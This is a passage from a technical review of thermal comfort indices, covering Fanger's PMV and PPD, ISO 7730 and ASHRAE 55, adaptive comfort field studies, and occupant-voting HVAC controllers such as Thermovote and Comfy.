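| Thermal load | -15.4 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| PMV | -0.81 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
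| PPD | 19% | 5% | 5% |

The person by the window is comfortable, and the person deep in the room is too cool. The 3 °C difference in operative temperature between their desks isn't enough to determine which desk is better, because that depends on what people are wearing and doing. In light summer clothing, 22 °C is too cool for desk work, but the sun makes up the difference at the window. With Roelofsen and colleagues' refitted curve, the desk deep in the room has a PMV of -0.66, with 14% of people predicted to be dissatisfied. The window desk's PMV stays at zero because changing the curve's slope has no effect when the thermal load is zero.

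A controller that calculated PMV at each desk could detect this difference but could not remove it with one heat source for the whole office. Warming the air and surfaces to about 24.7 °C would bring PMV at the desk deep in the room to zero. If the surroundings at the window stayed 6 °C warmer than the air, PMV at that desk would rise to about +0.9, with 21% dissatisfied. The designer would still have to decide which desk's PMV the controller should follow, or how to average the two.

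Even the PMV of zero at the window is an average over the whole body. The sun warms one side of the person while the air cools the other, and the equation can't distinguish this from an evenly warm room. ISO sets separate limits on local discomfort for such cases. PMV is a broader proxy for comfort than a thermostat reading, but a controller can still meet a PMV target while an occupant has cold feet.

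### Clothing and activity as inputs

The jacket in the last column raises PMV by as much as about 3 °C of heating. It is an ordinary garment; ASHRAE lists a thick double-breasted suit jacket at 0.48 clo. Activity also raises PMV. If the person deep in the room stood up and did light work at 1.6 met, PMV would rise from -0.81 to about zero with the same clothing, temperature and air speed past the body.

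Two of the index's six inputs therefore describe the occupants, so anyone can improve the score by changing those inputs as well as the room. This is often sensible, since putting on a jacket is cheaper than heating an office and people do it without being told. It is different when the building's operator decides for them, for example with a dress code meant to reduce heating. The jacket that suits the desk deep in the room would raise the predicted vote at the window desk from zero to about +0.7, with 16% dissatisfied.

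The equation also does not distinguish between ways of reaching a neutral score. Dressing people more warmly or keeping them on their feet could produce the same score as heating the room. ISO's *Moderate thermal environments* (1994), the second edition of the standard, warns that heavy clothing or too high a metabolic rate may itself cause discomfort, but PMV counts both only through their effect on the body's heat balance.

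An even easier way to raise the calculated PMV is to change the clothing value in the software. If an operator enters 1.0 clo while people are still in short sleeves, the calculated PMV deep in the room rises from -0.81 to +0.10, although nobody feels any warmer. An operator could also introduce this error by accident, by leaving the winter value in place in June.

This gives a conventional controller little scope, but only because its actuators are limited to valves, dampers and fans. If a designer let the same controller message occupants about what to wear, sending those messages would become another way to minimise PPD. Fanger's index widened the proxy beyond what thermostats used by making the occupants part of what a system could adjust. Whether that matters in practice depends on how designers use the index in optimisers (see "Comfort as a constraint in model predictive control") and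 learned rewards (see "Comfort as a reward in reinforcement learning").

### What a controller must measure or assume

To calculate PMV directly, a controller needs four measurements and estimates of the person's clothing and activity. An ordinary thermostat supplies only the air temperature. Humidity needs another sensor, air speed needs an anemometer, and mean radiant temperature usually needs a globe thermometer, a sensor inside a sphere that exchanges radiant heat with the room. All of these readings should apply to the place where the person sits, which is usually some distance from the thermostat.

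According to ISO, humidity has little influence near comfortable conditions, and designers can generally neglect it. In the example office, a drop in relative humidity from 50 to 30% lowers PMV by about 0.12. That is small compared with ISO's generally recommended comfort band of -0.5 to +0.5, but it matters more for category A, the strictest in the standard, which has a band of -0.2 to +0.2.

The two estimates cause larger errors. The window desk starts at exactly zero, in the middle of category A:

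- If the clothing value is wrong by 20%, an error that can occur even with a well-matched outfit, PMV moves to about -0.2 or +0.2, the edges of the category.
- If the operator enters 1.1 met, the figure for typing, in place of 1.2, PMV falls to -0.23 and the desk fails.
- If the clothing value leaves out the chair, it can miss about as much as the 20% error. ASHRAE puts the added insulation at 0.1 clo for a typical desk chair and up to 0.15 for a cushioned executive one.

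Clothing insulation and metabolic rate also change over the day. A winter business suit provides 1 clo of insulation when its wearer stands still, but only 0.48 clo when they walk at 90 steps a minute. People who have just arrived at work are usually warmer than the table value for desk work implies, because they have been walking. ISO handles this by averaging the inputs over the previous hour, which works better for minor fluctuations than for sudden changes such as the start of a meeting.

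Studies of measurement error reach a similar conclusion. In *The Role of Measurement Accuracy on the Thermal Environment Assessment*, D'Ambrosio (2011) found that the uncertainty from measuring instruments was close to the width of ISO's categories, which often made the classification of a room "a random operation". Carlucci and colleagues cite an analysis in which instruments that met the relevant standard still produced errors wider than category A, and even wider than the next category down. In *Uncertainty in the evaluation of the Predicted Mean Vote index*, Ricciu and Galatioto used a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. They concluded that users should carry the uncertainty through to the result, especially when the predicted mean vote is between -0.2 and +0.2.

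ISO has acknowledged that compliance with category A can be hard to verify, and suggested checking the equivalent range of operative temperature instead. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this probably amounts to assuming that every input except temperature is free of error. In practice, then, verifying the strictest category of predicted mean vote depends on something close to a simple temperature reading.

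Carlucci and colleagues report that designers and building managers sometimes choose the strictest category because they believe it ensures better comfort, although its equivalent in the European standard was intended only for fragile people in hospitals and care centres. They cite theoretical energy savings of 10 to 40% from moving to the next less strict category. A controller that has to keep the predicted mean vote within ±0.2 will use some of that energy to correct errors in its own inputs, which doesn't make anyone more comfortable.

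### Adoption and the 2025 edition

The first edition of the standard, ISO 7730, appeared in August 1984. Fourteen member countries approved it, and only the United Kingdom disapproved, on technical grounds. An annex recommended keeping PPD below 10%, which means a PMV between -0.5 and +0.5. For desk work, ISO translated this into an operative temperature of 20 to 24 °C in winter clothing of 1 clo and 23 to 26 °C in summer clothing of 0.5 clo. Building operators could therefore use the index without calculating it, by holding a temperature already worked out from PMV for assumed clothing and activity.

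The 1994 edition kept the equation and added a formula for draughts. It described the original subjects as North American and European, reported good agreement with later studies of Japanese subjects, and said the method should work in most of the world. The standard later divided indoor conditions into three categories, of which A is the strictest.

PMV also entered ASHRAE's Standard 55, and *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment* lists it in the 2020 edition. ASHRAE draws its comfort zones for clothing levels of 0.5 and 1.0 clo, with limits at votes of about -0.5 and +0.5, which correspond to 90% acceptance when conditions are uniform. The standard allows for another 10% of occupants to be dissatisfied because of draughts, cold floors and similar local problems, leaving its target of 80% acceptance.

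ISO published the fourth edition of ISO 7730 in September 2025. ISO lists three main changes from the 2005 edition, and a marked-up final draft gives the reasons for two of them:

- **The calculation program.** ISO corrected mistakes in it. The program is a binding part of the standard, so anyone who copied the old code into a controller has reason to check it against the new version.
- **The tables of PMV values.** ISO dropped them because, as its draft explains, most people now use a program.
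- **The sections on long-term evaluation, adaptation and diversity.** ISO removed these from the standard and moved them to a separate technical report, ISO/TR 23663.

The listed changes do not include the equation. Moving the material on adaptation and diversity leaves a shorter standard that covers the index and local discomfort. ISO still tells readers to use the standard with the technical report, and says that ethnic, national and geographical differences are important, especially in spaces without air conditioning. This is more cautious than its 1994 position.

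## Field studies and the adaptive comfort model

In the chamber experiments behind the predicted mean vote (PMV), researchers controlled all six inputs. In a working office, they can measure the air but have to estimate clothing and activity, and occupants have their own habits and expectations. Field studies show how accurately PMV predicts occupants' thermal sensation under those conditions.

### Ten offices around San Francisco

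In 1987 a team sponsored by ASHRAE studied ten office buildings in the San Francisco Bay Area, each for a week in winter and a week in summer. Schiller's *Comparison of Measured and Predicted Comfort in Office Buildings* reports 2,342 visits to 304 workers at their desks. At each visit the worker used a laptop to answer questions about thermal sensation, clothing and recent activity. The worker then stepped aside, and the researchers replaced the chair with a cart of instruments.

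Schiller grouped the votes by effective temperature $T^*$, in a newer version that refers to air at 50% humidity instead of saturated air, and fitted a line to the group averages:

$$\text{mean vote} = -5.83 + 0.26\,T^*$$

The average vote is zero (neutral) at 22.4 °C. For the workers' average clothing (0.55 clo) and activity (1.12 met), PMV predicts a neutral temperature of 24.8 °C, which is 2.4 °C too high.

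An error of that size changes which of the two desks in the example office is rated comfortable. PMV was -0.81 at the desk deep in the room, at 22 °C, and zero at the window desk, at 25 °C. The Bay Area line gives about -0.1 and +0.7 for the same desks. A controller that followed PMV would therefore add heat at a desk where the Bay Area workers would have felt close to neutral.

Schiller considered whether poor estimates of clothing or activity could explain the gap. A modified version of PMV, which was off by only about 1.5 °C, would have matched the votes if people had worn 0.80 clo in winter and 0.72 clo in summer, or if their activity level had been 1.75 met. Fanger's original needed even higher values. Schiller judged these figures unreasonable and concluded that the workers really preferred cooler rooms. That is probably partly right, but the clothing checklist left out chairs, and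 a desk chair adds 0.1 to 0.15 clo. If the chair's insulation replaced heating at the same rate as the jacket in the example office, it would account for 0.6 to 0.9 °C of the 2.4 °C.

Even at the best temperature, about 12% of the workers voted outside the three middle categories, compared with the 5% that Fanger's index of dissatisfaction (PPD) predicts. Clothing may explain some of this too. At around 22.5 °C, the recorded clothing insulation ranged from 0.23 clo (possibly an error on the form) to 1.14 clo. Dissatisfaction changed little over a range of 2 to 3 °C around the best temperature.

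A much simpler formula came closer to the measured neutral temperatures. Andris Auliciems had derived it from earlier field studies of office work, and its only input is the average indoor temperature $T_m$:

$$T_n = 5.41 + 0.73\,T_m$$

It predicted neutral temperatures of 22.1 °C in winter and 22.4 °C in summer. The measured values were 22.0 and 22.6 °C, while PMV predicted 24.4 and 25.0 °C.

### From indoor to outdoor temperature

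Auliciems reworked data that Michael Humphreys had collected. In the 1970s, Humphreys and Fergus Nicol published the first papers on what became the adaptive comfort model. They found that the temperature people call comfortable follows the average indoor temperature they live with. In naturally ventilated buildings, it also follows the average outdoor temperature for the month.

The indoor version would make a poor target for a controller. If the controller let the average indoor temperature rise by 1 °C, the formula would raise the target by 0.73 °C, so most of the error would disappear without any correction. The correlation may exist because people get used to a warmer room, but it can also arise because people who control their own heating choose the temperature they like. The outdoor version avoids the first problem because a controller can't change the weather.

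In the mid-1990s ASHRAE commissioned Richard de Dear and Gail Brager to develop the model from field data across the world's main climate zones. De Dear, Akimoto and colleagues (2013), in *Progress in thermal comfort research over the last twenty years*, describe the method. The database held about 21,000 questionnaires, each with measurements of the room, and about 9,000 came from naturally ventilated buildings. De Dear and Brager fitted a line to the votes in each building, solved it for the temperature at which the average vote was zero, and then related those temperatures to the weather. In the form that ASHRAE adopted in 2004, the result for naturally ventilated buildings is

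$$T_{comf} = 17.8 + 0.31\,T_{out}$$

where $T_{out}$ is the average outdoor temperature for the month. ASHRAE expects 80% of people to accept operative temperatures within 3.5 °C of $T_{comf}$.

A European project surveyed 26 offices in France, Greece, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom over about a year and produced a similar line, $18.8 + 0.33\,T_{out}$. Honeybee's *Comfort models*, the documentation of a building simulation tool, explains that the European standard weights recent days more heavily, while ASHRAE's version averaged the month evenly. For steady weather the two lines give these results:

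| | Mild month | Hot month |
|---|---|---|
| Average outdoor temperature | 15 °C | 28 °C |
| ASHRAE comfort temperature | 22.5 °C | 26.5 °C |
| ASHRAE band for 80% acceptance | 19 to 26 °C | 23 to 30 °C |
| European comfort temperature | 23.8 °C | 28.0 °C |

The European line depends more heavily on an assumption. Only 1,449 of that project's 4,655 questionnaires came from buildings running without heating or cooling, too few to fit a line for each building, so Nicol and Humphreys assumed that a vote changes by half a step per degree. On that assumption, someone who votes +1 at 26 °C has a neutral temperature of 24 °C. De Dear and colleagues point out that PMV implies about 0.29 of a step per degree for typical summer conditions, which would put the same person's neutral temperature at about 22.5 °C. They regard the true value as unsettled.

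### Where the adaptive model applies

De Dear and Brager proposed three ways in which people adapt. Their bodies acclimatise, they open windows or switch on fans, and they come to expect indoor temperatures that follow the weather. All three depend on circumstances, so in 2004 ASHRAE limited the model to buildings with no mechanical cooling installed, where people did roughly sedentary work and could open windows and change their clothes. The average outdoor temperature for the month had to be between 10 and 33.5 °C.

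The model also leaves out humidity. De Dear and Brager originally used an outdoor index that included it, but ASHRAE's committee substituted ordinary air temperature to make the calculation easier. ASHRAE later added an allowance for air speed, to account for fans. De Dear, Foldvary and colleagues (2016), in *Comfort is in the mind of the beholder*, explain that air speed in the database's naturally ventilated buildings averaged 0.3 metres per second when they were warmer than 25 °C. ASHRAE therefore raises the upper limit only for faster air, by 1.2 °C at 0.6 metres per second and by 2.2 °C at 1.2 metres per second. In the hot month above, that higher speed would extend the band to about 32 °C.

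Critics have objected that sorting buildings into air-conditioned and naturally ventilated is crude. De Dear and colleagues review evidence suggesting that occupants' control over conditions matters more than the type of equipment. In one naturally ventilated office in Berkeley, people with different degrees of control over the windows responded differently to the same conditions, even when their clothing and work were similar. In six Japanese office buildings whose occupants had more control than is usual with central air-conditioning, comfort temperature rose with outdoor temperature at a rate midway between those de Dear and Brager found for centrally air-conditioned and naturally ventilated buildings.

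Taking control away from occupants could therefore weaken the tolerance the model predicts. Sealing the windows and letting a central system vary the temperature between 23 and 30 °C would keep a building within the model's limits but remove part of the reason people accept those temperatures. The model is also more useful to a designer deciding whether a building needs cooling than to a controller, because it was written for buildings without cooling systems.

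### The worldwide test

By 2018 researchers had assembled a much larger collection, the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, from more than 50 field studies. Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues (2019) used it to test Fanger's index in *Analysis of the accuracy on PMV*. Of the database's 107,583 records, 56,771 had both a thermal sensation vote and enough measurements to calculate PMV. The team rounded the votes and predictions to the nearest point on the seven-point scale and counted how often they matched.

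The predicted mean vote (PMV) matched occupants' actual votes 34% of the time. The average error was 1.02 units on the seven-point scale, and PMV explained only 8% of the variation in the votes. It was most accurate when it predicted neutral, but even those predictions were right only 43% of the time. Its predictions of cold were right 7% of the time, compared with 14% for picking a point on the scale at random.

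PMV's accuracy was similar in air-conditioned buildings (35%) and naturally ventilated ones (34%), and lowest in homes (25%), where people have the most ways to adapt. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* (Du, Lian and colleagues, 2022) found a clearer difference in a Chinese database of 41,977 records. PMV was right 41.2% of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9% of the time in free-running buildings, which operate without heating or cooling.

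The adaptive model would predict that difference, but Humphreys and Nicol have suggested another explanation, that air-conditioned buildings stay closer to neutral, where PMV is most accurate. Du and colleagues tried three revised versions of PMV that allow for adaptation. None improved accuracy by more than 5%, so these corrections leave out much of what makes individual votes hard to predict.

Cheung and colleagues then tried predicting the votes from air temperature alone. They first set the temperature boundaries between cold, cool and the other categories by engineering judgement, then used a machine-learning method to choose the boundaries that maximised accuracy. The last row of the table gives the benchmark of always predicting neutral, which requires no measurements and is correct for 23,035 of the 56,771 votes.

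| Prediction rule | Correct votes |
|---|---|
| PMV, with six inputs | 34% |
| Air temperature, dividing lines set by judgement | 35% |
| Air temperature, dividing lines fitted to the data | 43% |
| "Neutral" every time | 41% |

Air temperature predicted individual votes better than PMV did, but the fitted rule beat always giving the same answer by only about two percentage points. The rule classed everything from 18 to 30 °C as neutral, so a controller using it would do nothing in a room at 29 °C. The result undermines PMV as a predictor of individual votes, but it doesn't show that air temperature can predict them either.

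### Does PMV work for groups?

PMV is meant for large groups, but in practice people also use it for individuals. *Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) gives the example of someone in a private office. This practice weakens the defense that comparing PMV with individual votes is unfair. Tartarini and Schiavon (2025) add in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models* that the standards never specify how many people make a large group.

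Cheung and colleagues tested the reply directly. They put together all the people with the same rounded PMV and averaged their votes, which should cancel most of the differences between individuals. The averages followed the line

$$\text{observed mean vote} = 0.41 \times PMV + 0.16$$

Groups for whom PMV predicted -3 (cold) voted about -1 on average, and groups for whom it predicted +3 (hot) voted about +1.4. If PMV predicted group averages correctly, the slope of average vote against PMV would be one. The mean error was 1.06, no smaller than for individuals.

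The reply is still partly right near the middle of the scale. On the fitted line, the error is only 0.16 at a PMV of zero and 0.43 at +1, though it is 0.75 at -1. The overall figure is high because the rare extremes count as much as the common middle categories. A controller that keeps a building near neutral rarely uses the part of the scale where the index is least accurate.

For the desk deep in the example office, the worldwide line converts a PMV of -0.81 to an average vote of about -0.2, compared with -0.1 from the Bay Area line. Both votes are closer to neutral than PMV predicts, but for different reasons. The Bay Area workers were about as sensitive to extra warmth as PMV assumes but preferred a lower temperature, while the worldwide averages show a much weaker response on both sides of neutral. Adaptation could produce this difference, because only the Bay Area workers shared a climate.

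### Guessed inputs

Errors in the inputs could also flatten the line. If half of the variation in calculated PMV came from wrong guesses about clothing and activity, the average vote would rise only half as fast as PMV, even if Fanger's equation were perfect. Cheung and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the inaccuracy comes from the equation and how much from the inputs, which dozens of teams collected with different instruments and procedures. They add that an index may not be useful in practice if trained researchers cannot supply its inputs accurately enough.

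Building operators have to guess more of the inputs to PMV than researchers do. De Dear, Foldvary and colleagues describe SAMBA, a desktop monitor that measures all four environmental inputs and sends its readings to a server every five minutes. The server calculates PMV from these readings, assuming an activity level of 1.2 met and using a statistical model to estimate clothing from the outdoor temperature at 6 a.m.

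The clothing estimate may be good on average, but it assigns everyone in the building the same clothing for the day. In the example office, adding a jacket changed PMV by 0.9, nearly a full step on the scale, and the calculation does not account for the jacket. The estimate also makes PMV depend indirectly on the weather, which the adaptive model uses directly.

In the field data, adding inputs did not make a better proxy when those inputs were guessed. The other five factors may still matter, and PMV may still work with accurate inputs. In chambers, where experimenters knew the clothing and activity, it predicted average votes well near neutral. An extra input helps only if it adds more information than error, and a table value for clothing may not.

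### Tight and wide temperature bands

If PMV were exact, keeping it closer to zero should satisfy more people. In *Are 'class A' temperature requirements realistic or desirable?*, Arens, Humphreys and colleagues (2010) tested this by using three databases of occupant satisfaction to compare the three classes of temperature range in the international and European standards. Class A, the tightest, brought no gain in satisfaction, and the difference between classes B and C was small. The data came from surveys of existing buildings, so a trial that switched settings might still detect a small benefit.

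The finding is plausible because class A allows such a narrow temperature range. With the example office's clothing and activity, class A's PMV limits of ±0.2 correspond to a range of about 1.3 °C, compared with about 3.3 °C for class B's limits of ±0.5. Keeping a room within the class A range means controlling temperature differences comparable to the day-to-day variation in one person's preferred temperature.

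A wider band saves energy in two ways. The building can drift for longer without heating or cooling, and when the equipment runs, it maintains a smaller temperature difference between indoors and outdoors. The zone in the earlier heat-balance example needed 500 watts of heating to stay at 22 °C when it was 2 °C outside. At 20 °C, the zone would lose 900 watts instead of 1,000. People, machines and the sun would still supply 500, so the heating would have to provide only 400, which is 20% less.

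The evidence supports giving up precision that occupants can't detect, so a controller would stop at the edge of the band and get no further reward for approaching its centre. The evidence doesn't support widening the band without limit. On the Bay Area line, the average vote is already -0.6 at 20 °C and +0.9 at 26 °C, so the seven-degree band that the adaptive model allows would probably leave many of those workers uncomfortable.

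### The removal of PPD from Standard 55

Cheung and colleagues report that ASHRAE removed PPD from the 2017 edition of Standard 55 because field studies had found that it was only weakly related to the dissatisfaction people expressed. The edition kept PMV and, according to ASHRAE (2017), added a requirement to calculate how direct sun changes occupants' comfort.

According to Cheung and colleagues' own analysis, PPD, the index ASHRAE removed, was more accurate than PMV. When they applied Fanger's PPD curve to people's actual votes, it came within one percentage point of the share who found conditions unacceptable at neutral, three points at slightly warm and eight at slightly cool. For votes further from neutral, it overestimated that share by 20 to 36 points. When they applied the curve to PMV, it failed almost everywhere. About a quarter of people found conditions unacceptable where PMV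 predicted neutral and PPD predicted 5% dissatisfied, and about three-quarters found them acceptable where PMV predicted cool or cold. Part of the mismatch may arise because the surveys asked whether conditions were acceptable, while PPD predicts dissatisfaction.

ISO kept both indices in its 2025 edition, and researchers still judge new controllers by PMV. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a study of a controller built on a large language model, counts a zone as comfortable when PMV is between -0.5 and +0.5. It notes that an earlier study reported fewer violations because its limits were wider, at ±0.7. Widening the limits can improve a controller's score even when room temperatures stay the same.

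Tartarini and Schiavon recommend using PMV only to judge whether conditions are within ±0.5. They found that outside that range, it indicates whether people are likely to be on the warm or the cool side but not by how much. A controller can use this to choose between heating and cooling, but not to determine whether people want either. In the same worldwide database, 68% of those who felt slightly warm wanted to be cooler and 54% of those who felt slightly cool wanted to be warmer, although Fanger's definition counts everyone in both groups as satisfied.

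## Votes, surveys and personal comfort models

Even a perfect prediction of thermal sensation would not show whether people want a room to be warmer or cooler, so some engineers have built controllers that adjust the setpoint in response to occupants' votes on a web page, phone or watch.

A vote reflects everything that affects the person who casts it, including sunlight, draughts and clothing, so the controller doesn't have to measure these separately. The controller can also stop making corrections when everyone votes neutral.

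### Turning votes into a setpoint

Ahmed, in *Method and apparatus for determining a thermal setpoint in a HVAC system*, a patent (US6145751) first assigned to Siemens Building Technologies, sets out one method:

1. Each occupant chooses one of seven labels, from cold to hot, on a web page. An identification code links that person to a part of the building and its thermostat.
2. The controller gives each label a typical temperature, such as 69 °F (20.6 °C) for cool and 71 °F (21.7 °C) for slightly cool.
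3. It averages these temperatures, weighted by the share of people who chose each label. If 75% feel slightly cool and 25% feel cool, the result is 0.75 × 71 + 0.25 × 69 = 70.5 °F (21.4 °C).
4. It compares the result with the setpoint. If the setpoint is 72 °F (22.2 °C), the room feels 1.5 °F too cool, so the controller raises the setpoint. It makes only a slight change each time to avoid overcorrecting.

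The votes replace the thermometer reading. The method still relies on an assumption about the average person, because it uses the same list of typical temperatures for everyone, whatever they are wearing.

Ahmed also proposes asking occupants four more questions, about draughts, humidity, activity and clothing, to calculate the predicted mean vote (PMV). In a further version, a neural network learns from past setpoints and predicts new ones from the weather, the day and the time, so the system can act without asking occupants.

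### The Thermovote experiment

*Thermovote* (Erickson and Cerpa, 2012) tested live voting in a university building in California. All 39 occupants of a five-zone office and a two-zone graduate laboratory took part. They voted on the seven-point sensation scale because people are poor judges of temperature in degrees. The temperatures occupants said they found comfortable differed from those they actually found comfortable by a root-mean-square error of 3.8 °F (2.1 °C).

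Every ten minutes, the controller averaged the occupants' latest votes. Anyone who had voted earlier that day but not in the last ten minutes counted as neutral. The controller then used Fanger's equation in reverse to find the temperature change that would cancel the average vote. It applied the change only if the room had already reached its current setpoint, since otherwise the equipment was still bringing the room to that temperature.

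Suppose four people have voted today, and one of them voted -2 in the last ten minutes while the others stayed silent. The silent three count as 0, so the average is -0.5. In the example office, warming the room by 1 °C raises PMV by about 0.3, so the setpoint rises by 0.5/0.3, or about 1.7 °C. If the person still feels cool once the room has warmed, they can vote again and the controller adds another correction. Erickson and Cerpa compare the occupants to part of a PID controller. Repeated votes work much like its integral term, which keeps correcting until no error remains, so Fanger's equation doesn't have to be accurate.

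The office went through three stages in winter. The first used a conventional setpoint, which the building's operators had calculated from PMV with assumed inputs. The second used a daily schedule that corrected this setpoint according to the first week's votes. The third used live votes.

| | Conventional setpoint | Learned schedule | Live votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 1 week | 1 week | 3 weeks |
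| Felt neutral | 0% | 19% | 67% |
| Satisfied or somewhat satisfied | 25% | 67% | 100% |

In the laboratory, where live voting ran for five months, satisfaction rose from zero to 80%. A sudden run of "warm" votes also led the researchers to a faulty air unit that had become stuck in a default setting that was too warm.

The comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because the conventional setpoint was so poor that 76% of office votes were on the cool side. The office zones ended up 1.2 °C warmer on average, and a manager might have achieved much of the improvement just by raising the setpoint by that amount. The study also had no comparison group.

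Energy use was 10.1% lower than on similar past days. Erickson and Cerpa attribute this to smaller temperature differences between neighbouring rooms, which reduced the heat flowing through the walls. The laboratory also became 1.8 °C cooler, which alone would reduce heating. Voting would probably increase energy use in a building that was too cold throughout.

### Comfy

Comfy, a commercial system for offices, responds to each vote within minutes. *Control for the People*, a 2016 paper by Baker and Hoyt, describes its use at 16 sites in the United States and India. Comfy had then been running for about three years. Baker and Hoyt both worked for Building Robotics, the company that developed it.

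When someone clicks "Cool My Space", Comfy takes over the air supply to that zone. It lowers the thermostat settings so that the heating coil stays off, sends a strong flow of cool air for two minutes and a weaker flow for eight, and then returns control to the building's own system. "Warm My Space" sends heated air, or reduces the flow of cool air if the zone has no heating coil. A conflicting request stops the current flow, so the latest request takes precedence.

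Comfy also learns from the requests. Requests for warmth raise the heating setting for that time of day, and requests for cooling lower the cooling setting. In the example office, repeated afternoon requests from the person at the window desk would increase cooling during the sunny hours, without a sun sensor. The extra cooling would also chill the person deep in the room, who would then have to request warmth.

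The average request for warmth came at 21.8 °C and the average request for cooling at 23.3 °C. Individuals differed much more. About 10% of users asked for cooling at an average of less than 20.6 °C, and almost 10% asked for warmth at an average of more than 23.3 °C. These temperatures are wall thermostat readings, so badly placed sensors or direct sun may explain some of the odd requests.

In conference rooms, requests for cooling far outnumbered requests for warmth, and Baker and Hoyt suspect that some people who asked for cooling wanted fresh air. If so, those votes partly made up for the fact that a thermostat can't detect stale air, but the controller recorded them as a preference for lower temperatures.

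Baker and Hoyt analysed clicks. They did not measure energy use at the sites or ask whether people had become more comfortable.

### Personal comfort models

A personal comfort model learns from one person's past votes to predict what that person will want next, which reduces the chore of voting all day. In *Personal comfort models based on a 6‐month experiment*, 20 people in Singapore answered questions on a smartwatch about six times a day for 180 days. The main question was whether they would prefer to be warmer, cooler or the same. The watch recorded heart rate, and sensors on its strap recorded skin temperature and the air temperature near the wrist. Other sensors measured conditions at home, at work and near a bag that each person carried.

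The researchers trained seven types of machine-learning model for each person. For all but one type, the median accuracy on answers the model had not seen was about 78%. Accuracy ranged from 56% to 99% across participants. Accuracy stopped improving after about 250 to 300 answers, or roughly 50 days at six a day.

Personal models were about 37% more accurate than PMV, but this is weak evidence about Fanger's equation itself, because the researchers had to assume the air speed and estimate clothing from four categories. The personal models' accuracy also comes partly from people giving the same answer most of the time. "No change" made up 58% of all answers, and two participants wanted to be cooler more than 90% of the time. A model can predict such people's answers accurately without learning much about how they respond to temperature.

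A controller needs predictions that are accurate and that change sensibly with temperature. Some of the models could switch from "warmer" to "cooler" and back as the temperature rose, which could make the heating unstable. The researchers preferred a linear model that avoids this. They did not use any of the models to control a room.

### Reading skin temperature from a camera

Wearable sensors still need the occupant's cooperation. Li, Menassa and colleagues (2020), in *HEAT*, used a low-cost thermal camera to measure the temperature of the face from a distance. Ten students sat in a windowless office while the room warmed and cooled between 22 and 28 °C, and voted every three minutes. The system needs two models for each person:

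- One predicts comfort from the temperature of the cheek.
- The other predicts how the cheek temperature will change with the room temperature. In a cooling room, it fell by 0.19 to 0.35 °C for each degree, depending on the person.

A controller can use the two models together to estimate whether someone would be comfortable at a setpoint it has not yet tried. Without the second model, it could detect that someone was cold but could not estimate how much heat would help.

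The comfort model was right between 41% and 81% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among the three answers. Li and colleagues left four of the ten students out of the next step because those students' models were less informative. The system predicted that the other six would all be comfortable at 25.3 or 25.4 °C. The researchers did not test those setpoints on a working heating system, so it is not known whether the six would have been comfortable.

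### Combining the preferences of three people

Knowing more about each occupant doesn't remove conflicts between occupants. Jung and Jazizadeh give the example of three people in one room who prefer 21, 25 and 25.5 °C in *Comparative assessment of HVAC control strategies*. The table compares three simple ways to choose a setpoint for them. The last gives the person who prefers 21 °C three times the weight of each of the others, on the assumption that this person is three times as sensitive to a change in temperature.

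| Rule | Setpoint | Distance from each preference |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.8 °C | 2.8, 1.2 and 1.7 °C |
| Median | 25.0 °C | 4.0, 0 and 0.5 °C |
| Mean weighted by sensitivity | 22.7 °C | 1.7, 2.3 and 2.8 °C |

The mean leaves all three people more than a degree from the temperature they want. The median suits two of them and leaves the third 4 °C too warm. The weighted mean gives the most weight to the person who suffers most from each degree of deviation, but it would give 24.6 °C if the two who like warmth were the sensitive ones. Choosing between these rules requires deciding whose discomfort counts for more, which can't be settled by comfort data alone.

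Jung and Jazizadeh simulated a different rule that accounts for each person's sensitivity to temperature. The controller first moves the setpoint in the direction most people want. When equal numbers want it warmer and cooler, the controller compares how much another step would change each person's probability of comfort. In one case, going from 21 to 22 °C would cut one person's probability by 48 percentage points and raise another's by 23, so the controller stays at 21 °C.

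They compared this rule with two that ignore sensitivity, for groups of two to ten simulated people. Accounting for sensitivity changed the setpoint in 86% of cases. Each case is a statistical comparison across many groups, so the setpoint may not have changed in 86% of rooms. The paper gives the count as 134 out of 152, which would be 88%, but its tables list 156 comparisons, which gives 86%.

The figure was 60% for comfort profiles built directly from real people's votes and 97% for 15 artificial profiles generated from published models of six people. Some comparisons covered more than 6,000 combinations of the same 15 profiles, so even a tiny difference could be statistically significant. The sensitivity rule gave a higher average probability of comfort, but its advantage shrank as groups got larger.

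Following occupants' preferences doesn't always save energy. In a second simulation, reported in *Energy Saving Potentials of Integrating Personal Thermal Comfort Models*, Jung and Jazizadeh estimated an average chance of 70 to 80% that it would reduce energy use in a building with several zones. The result depended most on which people happened to share a zone. A group that likes a cool office in summer will need more cooling than a standard setpoint would provide.

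### Exaggerated votes

The rule for combining preferences also affects whether people have a reason to misreport them. If the person who prefers 21 °C claims to prefer 18 °C, the mean falls from 23.8 to 22.8 °C. Claiming 12.5 °C would bring the mean to exactly 21 °C. The median stays at 25 °C in both cases, because the middle preference hasn't changed.

Nobody in this room can get a better result by lying when the median sets the temperature. The person in the middle already has the temperature they want. The person who prefers 21 °C could move the median only by claiming to want more than 25 °C, which would make the room even warmer.

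Erickson and Cerpa saw signs of exaggeration in Thermovote. In one office zone most votes were "cold", but a minority voted "hot" often enough that the researchers suspected an attempt to cancel the majority. They considered a three-point scale, which would prevent exaggeration but also hide whether most people were slightly warm or very hot. The median discards much of the same information. A rule weighted by sensitivity keeps that information but gives people a reason to seem more sensitive than they are.

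The median also works badly if the system counts silence as neutral. When two of five occupants vote "cold" and the other three don't vote, the median is zero and the controller does nothing. A controller that used the mean would respond, but exaggerated votes would also sway it.

### Who votes, and what silence means

People are more likely to vote when something is wrong. *Upscaling participatory thermal sensing* (Sanguinetti, Pritoni and colleagues, 2017) describes the first 23 months of TherMOOstat, a system through which anyone on campus at the University of California, Davis, could report on room temperatures. Facilities staff read the reports and decided what to change. In a survey of users, discomfort was by far the most common reason for submitting a report, although 16% sometimes submitted one out of boredom.

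Who voted depended on how the university collected votes. Staff made up 4% of those who voted through the university's web portal and 42% of those who used a later mobile app. The system received about 900 reports a month at first, but participation then declined. One user warned, "If the situation doesn't change I'll stop using the service."

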